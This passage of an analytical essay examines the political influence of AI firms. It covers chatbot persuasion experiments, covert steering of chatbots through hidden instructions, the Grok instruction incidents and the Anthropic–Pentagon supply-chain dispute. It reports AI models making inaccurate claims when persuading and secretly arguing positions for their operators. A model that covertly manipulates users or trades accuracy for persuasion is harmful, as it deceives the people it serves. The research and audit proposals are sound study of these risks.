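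Experiments on real social media feeds have found weaker effects. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithm to a feed with the newest posts first during the 2020 election. The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly over three months.

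However, switching an algorithm off may not reverse its effect on people's political views. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and off for 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, over about seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became slightly more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). Moving the other way had no such effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off.

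The X experiment shows that a company's product can move political opinion without an obvious campaign, but not that Elon Musk, who had bought the company the year before, wanted that result. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that when Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, under different owners, the algorithm favoured right-wing content.

### What a chatbot can do in one conversation

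Unlike a list of links, a chatbot can respond to its user's particular doubts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 AI models on 76,977 adults in Britain, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o raised agreement by almost 12 points compared with a control group, and xAI's Grok 3 raised it by 9.

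These are points on a scale of agreement, so a 12-point effect does not mean that 12% of people changed sides. Someone who goes from 20 to 32 still disagrees. Conversation also accounted for only part of the effect. In the same experiments, conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, so reading the message had roughly two-thirds of the effect.

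The owner of a model controls much of what makes it persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. The most persuasive methods also tended to make models less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

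But much of this is available to people outside the leading firms. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small, freely available model and added a system that picked the most persuasive of several possible replies. The result was at least as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. A political campaign could therefore have its own persuasive chatbot, but it would lack the large number of people who already talk to ChatGPT or Gemini for other reasons.

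A second set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with professional canvassers and 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared in advance. The AI models moved opinion by about 14 points on the same kind of scale, compared with 8.3 for the debaters and 6.9 for the canvassers. The models' advantage came from how much they could write, averaging 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

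People were also bad at noticing when the AI misled them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. An AI's owner could therefore put winning an argument ahead of accuracy without necessarily losing the user's trust, at least within one conversation.

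Most of each effect faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the effect of AI fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable by then.

One of the 2026 experiments measured behaviour as well as opinions, by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either. Neither set of experiments measured how people voted.

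### Eight weeks of covert argument

The researchers in all of these AI experiments paid people to have the persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to what people fear from an AI firm. They built a general-purpose chatbot with web search and other familiar features, recruited registered voters in three American states, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. Then they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

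One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, and everyone else had one about an unrelated topic.

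To make the results easier to interpret, Velez and colleagues treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a "yes" vote in a hypothetical referendum. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for one open conversation. The margin of error on the covert result runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero. Covert argument did have a detectable effect on a more sensitive three-question index, but at 0.034 standard deviations it was about a tenth of the open conversation's effect. It was also smaller than the 0.12 standard deviations that Gauthier and colleagues found for X's algorithm, though the two experiments measured opinions on different subjects.

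Covert persuasion had so little effect partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Still, 40% of the group never encountered it.

The argument was also weak when it appeared. In a typical conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but they didn't change their minds any more. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on those who received the covert argument at 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

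Some features of the experiment made persuasion easier than it would be in ordinary life. Few Americans have firm opinions about basic income, the topic is relevant to many everyday conversations about work and money, and the researchers paid participants to use the chatbot at least ten times a week. But a determined company might persuade people more effectively. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could also train the model to be more persuasive. The researchers also told the chatbot to be restrained, and participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

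### From opinions to votes

Even a lasting change of opinion on one policy may not change how someone votes. If a chatbot persuades someone to support basic income, they may still vote for a candidate who opposes it, because of the candidate's party, character or views on other matters. The users who became more conservative on X did not change their party identification. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, which summarises that research, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. A change of opinion also affects an election only if the person turns out to vote.

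A referendum on a single policy, such as California's vote on Proposition 22, comes closest to what the experiments measured. An AI firm could one day face a similar vote on AI. Multiplying the effect on each person by the share of voters reached gives a rough estimate of how much the firm's chatbot could shift the vote. Suppose that six million people vote, about as many as voted in Florida in the 2000 presidential election, and that half of them regularly use the chatbot.

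| What the chatbot does | Share of voters reached | Effect on those reached | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues covertly for eight weeks | 50% | 1 point | 30,000 |
| Argues openly just before the vote | 1% | 21 points | 12,600 |
| Argues openly just before the vote | 5% | 21 points | 63,000 |
| Argues openly five to ten months earlier | 5% | about 3 points | about 9,000 |

The effects in the first three rows come from Velez and colleagues. The last row assumes that the 21-point effect would fade as quickly as the effects in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which nobody has tested. The shares of voters are also assumptions. For covert argument, "reached" means only that a person uses the chatbot, because the 1-point average already includes people who never encountered the argument. Given that average's margin of error, the result could be anything from a loss of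 48,000 votes to a gain of 111,000.

On these figures, open persuasion just before a vote would match covert persuasion if only about one in 21 of the chatbot's users had the conversation. It is hard to say whether that many would. According to figures from Anthropic that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections and voting, and about 0.01% were requests for advice on how to vote. But these are shares of conversations, not users, and a person who has hundreds of conversations may well have one about an election. People who bring up politics also tend to have the firmest views.

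George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes, so 269 Bush voters switching to Al Gore would have changed the result. At the rates in the experiments, changing that many votes would take about 27,000 users of a covertly biased chatbot, or about 1,300 open conversations. These figures probably exaggerate the danger, since Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election than on basic income. A margin of 537 votes is also so small that almost anything could have decided the election, and no company could have known in advance that Florida would be so close.

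Proposition 22, with 58.6% in favour, would have been much harder to reverse because its opponents needed to change the minds of about 8.6% of voters. Covert argument with a 1-point effect could not have done this even if every Californian voter had used the same chatbot. Open argument could have, but only if about 41% of voters had had the conversation shortly before voting.

Facebook's voting message had a tiny effect on each person but reached tens of millions of people in a day. A persuasive conversation with a chatbot has a large effect, but a company cannot make many people have one. An AI firm that could combine that effect with Facebook's reach would have more power over public opinion than the platforms do, but the one long experiment on covert persuasion suggests that this is difficult.

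### Have owners steered their chatbots?

Owners can change what their chatbots tell people. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and it began publishing those instructions. A few months earlier, users had found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval.

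Both cases show that a short instruction can change a chatbot's answers for a great many users at once, and the earlier instruction plainly favoured the company's owner. But neither case proves that Musk ordered the change or that anyone at xAI was trying to influence an election or a law. Musk had himself made claims like the one about South Africa, which is a reason to suspect his involvement but not proof of it. If xAI's explanations are true, one employee could change the political content of a widely used chatbot without permission, which is also worrying.

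The other case is the AI-generated news site that, according to Barnett, an AI company apparently funded. His source, an April 2026 article by T. Johnston in Model Republic, makes a narrower claim in its headline, that "OpenAI's super PAC appears to be funding it". This presumably refers to Leading the Future, which is legally separate from OpenAI. Donations from the company's president, Greg Brockman, are not donations from the company. The headline therefore alleges a link between the site and the super PAC, but it is not evidence that OpenAI paid for the site or directed what it published.

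Even if the allegation were true, the site would also be a different kind of influence from a chatbot secretly biased toward its owner. Anyone can use an AI model to write articles and put them on a website without controlling ChatGPT, and those articles do not reach people through a product they already trust. The site has more in common with the super PACs' election advertising.

There is no proven case of an AI firm secretly using its chatbot to win a political fight, but the cases that become public are likely to be the least subtle ones. People noticed the problem with Grok because it talked about South Africa to users who had asked about baseball. It would be much harder to notice if a chatbot were slightly more sympathetic to its owner when users asked about AI regulation.

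Owners can also influence politics openly. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides of a campaign rely on AI, the firms that supply it can favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. For example, a firm could let its model argue against a tax on data centres but have it refuse to argue for one. Users would notice the refusal, but the firm could present it as an ordinary rule about political content.

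### Competition, leaks and audits

Competition probably limits AI firms more than it limited Google. Epstein and Li put Google's share of searches outside mainland China at about 92%, so a biased Google would have had no rival large enough to offset it. People who distrust one chatbot can switch to another. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, participants who received covert arguments rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or continue using it. They did not use it noticeably less during the experiment, but the researchers were paying them to use it.

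Noticing bias may not protect people from it either. Epstein and Li describe an earlier experiment with more than 2,000 people in which the 8.6% who recognised the bias in their search results shifted even further in the direction of the bias than the others. Competition would also do little to protect users on questions where the leading AI firms want the same thing. If the firms all opposed a law that made them liable for harm, and all their chatbots leaned that way, a user could not escape the bias by switching. The firms have less to gain from steering users on abortion or gun control, where they have no obvious interest and would risk offending many customers.

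A company that tries this also risks a leak. Employees who disapproved could go to a journalist, as Snowden did with the surveillance programmes. But steering a chatbot through its instructions may take very few people. Velez and colleagues needed only one undisclosed change to their chatbot's instructions, and xAI says someone acting without approval made the changes to Grok. Training a model to favour a position would probably involve more staff and leave more records, which would make a leak more likely.

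Outsiders can also test a chatbot directly. Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so auditors could ask the same questions repeatedly and look for changes. A general push to the left or right would affect answers on many subjects and be easier to find. Epstein and Li complain that search results disappear without leaving a record. Testing a chatbot avoids this problem only if somebody saves its answers before a dispute begins.

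Velez and colleagues did not test whether such an audit would work. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may answer a real user differently from an auditor with a new account. An auditor would also have to distinguish deliberate bias from the changes that come with any model update. Publishing a chatbot's instructions, as xAI did, would expose a crude political command but not a preference learned in training.

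### What would settle the matter

A public archive of chatbot answers would be the most useful evidence on whether outsiders can detect a firm steering opinion. Independent researchers could ask all the leading chatbots the same questions every day, from accounts with different histories, including questions on subjects in which the owners have a stake, such as copyright, liability and data centres. If one firm's chatbot became more favourable to its owner just as a legislature took up one of these subjects, while the others stayed the same, that would be a strong sign of steering. The researchers could first test their method by secretly biasing a chatbot of their own and seeing whether the people analysing the answers noticed.

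Researchers could get better evidence on persuasion by repeating the eight-week experiment during a real referendum campaign, with a model that its developers had trained to persuade. They would need to measure opinion again near polling day and record how many people discuss the issue with a chatbot when nobody pays them to. They could not check individual votes, because the ballot is secret, and even Facebook's researchers could only find out who had voted. But the new study could bias the chatbot in some randomly chosen districts and compare the referendum results there with those elsewhere, though an ethics board might not allow it.

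Neither kind of research would reveal a company's motive. Investigators would need internal records showing who changed the instructions or the training data, who approved the change, and what they expected it to achieve. A court or a legislature can demand such records, but an outside auditor can only request them.

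## Military and security interest in AI firms

Armed forces and intelligence agencies now buy from AI firms, which can strengthen the firms politically or expose them to pressure. A firm whose product the military needs can bargain over terms. But a government that regards the product as vital to national security can threaten the firm with legal penalties, whereas an Uber rider who disliked the company's terms could only stop using the app. Judges are also reluctant to overrule the government on security.

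### What security agencies wanted from the platforms

Security agencies mostly wanted the platforms' data. Under PRISM, a programme that Snowden exposed in 2013, the National Security Agency (NSA) used secret legal orders to obtain users' communications from the platforms and other internet companies. Yahoo had fought such an order in a secret court and lost, and the government had threatened to fine it $250,000 a day if it did not comply. So the government coerced the platforms too, but only to get data, and it did not interfere with the rest of their business. After the disclosures, the largest platforms campaigned together for limits on surveillance, and Congress passed some in 2015.

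Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is a closer comparison with what later happened to Anthropic. Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. In 2018, after thousands of its employees signed a protest letter, Google announced it would not renew its Maven contract. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff later complained that Google's work in China was indirectly helping the Chinese military. But Google lost little apart from the Maven work. The Pentagon did not try to stop anyone else from doing business with Google, and in 2022 it made Google one of four companies sharing a cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

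### The break between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic refused much less than Google had, and the government punished it far more severely. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the dispute in detail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The company passed an 18-month security vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million.

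Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which Claude would choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and could not see what the military did with Claude. Asked in June 2026 about an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company did not know whether Claude had been involved, but that if it had, this would not have broken Anthropic's rules.

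In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not foreseen. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, whom the Trump administration calls the secretary of war, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI permit "any lawful use".

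Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which can bar a supplier from defence work on the grounds that it endangers national security. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry towards national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. This second threat treated Claude as indispensable, which conflicted with the first threat's premise that it was too dangerous to use.

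Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic, was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei and told him, "I think we are very close here."

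### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws with similar purposes but different wording. Anthropic challenged both designations on March 9, in separate courts, because Congress requires challenges under one of the laws to be filed in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
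| What they might do | Sabotage, add harmful functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, add harmful functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| What the Pentagon can do | Exclude the supplier from work on national security systems | Bar contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, September 25, 2026 (2–1) |

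Lin found hardly any evidence for the first designation. The whole justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their ban. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach Claude once the model is running on a military system, and that the military tests each new version before using it. The government did not contest this. The only remaining justification was a loss of trust, which Michael blamed mainly on Anthropic's demands and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

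Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had not given it a chance to answer the charges beforehand. She also held that the law applies to covert sabotage, not to a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms. The government conceded that Hegseth's ban on all dealings with Anthropic had no legal basis. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

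In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a D.C. Circuit majority of Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude under the second law. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the opinion by the news site Bot Mutiny, quotes the judges as saying that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's inability to alter a model already in use did not reassure the judges, who reasoned that the military would need newer versions and that Anthropic would train those too.

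Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she read it as covering only deliberate and deceptive acts. Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being officially declared a threat to national security.

Both rulings can stand because the two laws define the risk differently. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The two courts' views of the government's motive are harder to reconcile, since the D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. But Lin was also judging Trump's order and Hegseth's wider ban, which went well beyond the military's own purchases and came with public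 insults. The evidence of retaliation is much stronger for those measures than for a decision to keep Claude off military systems.

Together, the rulings bar Anthropic from Pentagon contracts and subcontracts but leave it free to sell to other agencies. Defence contractors may use Claude in work that is not for the Pentagon. MeriTalk, a site covering government technology, described the same position after the courts' first orders in April. By early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. It had even removed them from the Maven Smart System, the successor to the project that Google left in 2018.

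Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but if the full court reverses this ruling, the Pentagon will lose the power that matters most here.

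### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon has a good argument that a military should not depend on a supplier's restrictions. Voters can remove the officials who decide how to fight a war, but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, points out the practical problem that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk in wartime even if it never intends sabotage.

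AI makes this worse because nobody can fully inspect a model. Government lawyers told Lin's court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). At the appeal hearing, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Tests can only show how a model behaved in the situations the testers thought of, and a war will produce situations they did not foresee.

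Even clear restrictions can lead to disputes about what they cover. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, the Pentagon learned that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. The D.C. Circuit thought this had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin gave the episode little weight, because Anthropic had done nothing to stop the use and Amodei had confirmed that he did not object. According to Michael, Anthropic had said in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its prohibitions. A commander would have good reason to reject that arrangement.

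The Pentagon also said that it did not want to do what Anthropic prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two prohibitions would have restricted it little. The Pentagon could reply that the principle matters more than these particular uses, since a supplier that can set two limits could later set more.

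This is a sound reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to help it change suppliers. It does not explain why the housing finance regulator should stop using Claude, or why a company that supplies the army with boots should not use it for its accounts. The Pentagon did have a narrower reason to exclude Claude formally, which was that other companies had built Claude into products they sold to it. The D.C. Circuit accepted that checking every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow and uncertain. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules seem able to deal with unwanted subcontractors, and that Michael had not explained in his memo why they would not.

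### What it cost Anthropic, and what its rivals did

The Pentagon contract was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of the $14 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported in February 2026, so the company could afford to lose it.

Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic was a much greater danger to the company. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times the contract's annual value. It expected to lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. More than a hundred business customers asked whether it was still safe to work with Anthropic, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. An investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr. dropped a planned investment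 of hundreds of millions of dollars.

These figures are Anthropic's own estimates, made while seeking relief in court. The government pointed to reports that the company's revenue had kept growing in April and June. Lin gave those reports little weight because she had already blocked the measures on March 26. In April the D.C. Circuit described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. With the wider ban gone, the lasting loss is probably well below what Anthropic feared but larger than the loss of the contract alone.

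Anthropic's rivals were ready to replace it. Google, OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to supply GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform, and Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a new agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, shortly before the United States went to war with Iran. The two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to staff. Amodei had an interest in criticising a competitor, but OpenAI had accepted a deal without the limits Anthropic sought.

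Rivals took the work, but much of the industry opposed the punishment of Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company in their personal capacities. Four trade associations, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, also filed one (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). Trade groups told Lin's court that the measures had caused confusion over their members' contracts and that they feared the same treatment. Anthropic lost at the D.C. Circuit, although fifteen briefs there supported it and one supported the government. The signatories on Anthropic's side included 149 former judges, retired military leaders and a group of Catholic theologians.

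Culpepper described a similar situation in British banking, where separate companies were easier to handle than a united industry. The Pentagon could punish one AI firm because others would sell it something similar. If all the leading firms had insisted on the same two prohibitions, Hegseth would have had to accept them, try to force the firms to comply, or fight wars without the best models.

### What AI firms have that governments want

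The government still needed Anthropic after the ban. On April 7, less than six weeks after Trump had said "we don't need it, we don't want it", Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity work. The company briefed senior officials and later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. According to news reports cited by Lin, the NSA, which is part of the department that had designated Anthropic a danger to its systems, had begun using Mythos.

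The December 5, 2026 joint statement on cryptography by Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI shows this mutual dependence more clearly. The companies said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and are keeping their methods secret. They also said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer encryption standards that the government wants everyone to adopt.

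The government had already issued its own, somewhat inconsistent warnings on December 2. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the NSA, on its own, called the discoveries "a significant threat", but found no immediate and widespread threat in a joint statement with two other federal bodies. The Axios report *The world is not ending*, by Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), describes how the companies and the Trump administration coordinated to calm the fears that followed.

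The NSA has long employed some of the world's best codebreakers, yet it learned from two companies about weaknesses in encryption that it is supposed to understand better than anyone. Telling the government first is not in itself a sign of unusual influence, since security researchers often warn the people responsible for a system before publishing a flaw. But the findings give the companies something valuable to offer, and they give the state a strong reason to want a say in what the companies research and whom they tell. The companies have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their best models and let officials advise on publication, measures a government might otherwise have tried to impose.

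The joint statement also notes that "American labs are not the only research labs", which recalls the industry's usual argument about a race with China. The argument is useful to a firm that wants to avoid regulation, because it is hard for officials to dismiss and for outsiders to test. But it does not always help the firms, since others use it to support controls on exporting AI chips. It also gives neither side much of an advantage in a dispute where both can appeal to it. Hegseth could use it to demand Claude without restrictions, but Anthropic's supporters can use it too. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, was among those who urged the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that supporters claimed Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI.

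### State control and part-ownership

Some people expect the state to go further and take charge of AI development. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would be running a project to build superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could be trusted with such a weapon. The same year, a congressional commission on China called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. But the commission wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI and cloud companies, which would have made the government a bigger customer of these firms rather than their owner.

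Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was closer to direct control. The Act lets the president put military orders ahead of other customers', but it is much less clear whether the president could use it to make a company supply a product on terms it had never offered, or retrain a model to remove restrictions. Seizing a company outright would be harder still without new legislation. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War. Bills to let the government block dangerous models would give officials narrower control, allowing them to stop a release but not to direct what a company builds.

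The US government set a more recent precedent for part-ownership in August 2025, when it took a stake of nearly 10% in the chipmaker Intel, largely in exchange for subsidies it had already promised. A similar stake in an AI firm would give the public a share of the profits and perhaps some say in how the firm behaves. It could also make the firm more powerful, because a government that owned part of OpenAI, for example, would lose money whenever it regulated the company strictly. The government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it gained a financial interest in Intel without much control.

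Nationalisation would remove this conflict of interest, but also a check on the state. Anthropic could refuse to let Claude be used for mass surveillance because it was a separate company with other customers. An AI laboratory inside the Pentagon could not have taken Hegseth to court. But a private company's refusal protects the public only as long as its owners want it to, and only on the subjects they choose. Congress could prohibit the same uses by law, which would take the decision away from both Amodei and Hegseth.

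In China, the state clearly has the upper hand over technology companies. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support the work of the intelligence services. In 2020 regulators halted the stock market debut of Ant Group, then expected to be the largest in history, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them. State bodies have also taken stakes of about 1% in units of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake came with a board seat. Companies still have some influence, and in 2023 the government softened its draft rules on AI chatbots after hearing from industry. But a Chinese firm in Anthropic's position could hardly have published its refusal, sued the defence ministry and won in one of two courts.

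### Which side could do without the other

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the best evidence so far of whether it depended on Anthropic. It ordered the removal to be completed within 180 days of early March, and by early October it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. If military users did their work just as well with other models, the Pentagon did not depend on Anthropic. If they lost abilities that mattered during the war with Iran, or if the Pentagon quietly returns to Anthropic for a stronger model, the company had more leverage than the outcome suggests. An independent comparison of the same tasks before and after the change would help show which is true.

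The Pentagon's replacement of one American supplier with others would be weaker evidence about its dependence on AI firms as a group, because replacing them all would be far more difficult. If OpenAI or Google insisted on a real restriction in a contract and kept the military's business, that would be a sign of the firms' collective strength. It would be a sign of weakness if every supplier accepted "any lawful use" because each had seen what happened to Anthropic. With four firms close to the frontier, the Pentagon can always threaten to switch, but the threat would be empty if one firm moved well ahead of the others.

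The government's share of an AI firm's revenue is a poor measure of how much the firm depends on it. The Pentagon agreement provided less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, yet officials could threaten billions of dollars by frightening the company's other customers. A better measure is how much of a firm's income comes from companies that also sell to the government, and whether the courts would let officials pressure the firm through those companies. Lin's ruling makes such pressure harder, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it easier to exclude a firm from military work.

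The contract terms would be the best evidence of who conceded to whom, but the public rarely sees them. The emails between Amodei and Michael became public only because Anthropic sued.

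## Dependence on chips, electricity and local permits

A company building a data centre cannot start first and seek permission later, as Uber did. It needs suitably zoned land, a grid connection and often a tax break, so it has to bargain with officials when the project has no local users but already has opponents living nearby.

Loyal users would do little to help an AI company get a data centre approved. Someone in Ohio who uses ChatGPT every day can keep using it if the data centre goes to Indiana. Airbnb had a similar weakness in New York. Neighbours of a data centre put up with noise, traffic and perhaps higher electricity bills for a chatbot that people everywhere can use. Companies that want to build therefore have little platform power to draw on and rely on structural power, offering towns investment, construction jobs and tax revenue.

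Elon Musk's xAI tried something like Uber's method. In 2024, it began running gas turbines to power its Memphis data centre about a year before the county granted a permit, arguing that temporary turbines did not need one. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, traces much of today's opposition to the Black-led groups that challenged xAI there. If that is right, the way xAI got its electricity quickly has made it harder for other companies to build.

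### The size of one site

Meta plans a data centre of up to 1.4 gigawatts in Piqua, Ohio, a city of 20,000 people (Stanciuc 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Running at full power all year, it would use as much electricity as about 1.1 million American homes, or nearly a quarter of the homes in Ohio. Nexus Hubbard, a Texas site meant mostly for Anthropic, is to have 6.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. These figures are upper limits, since data centres seldom run at full capacity.

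Sites this large can disturb a region's grid. On July 22, 2026, after a routine grid fault, data centres using nearly 3.9 gigawatts switched to their own generators without warning. PJM (2026), which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, called it the largest such transfer in its history. Grid operators must keep supply and demand equal from second to second, so a sudden fall in demand can be as dangerous as the failure of several power stations.

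### Zoning, then the grid

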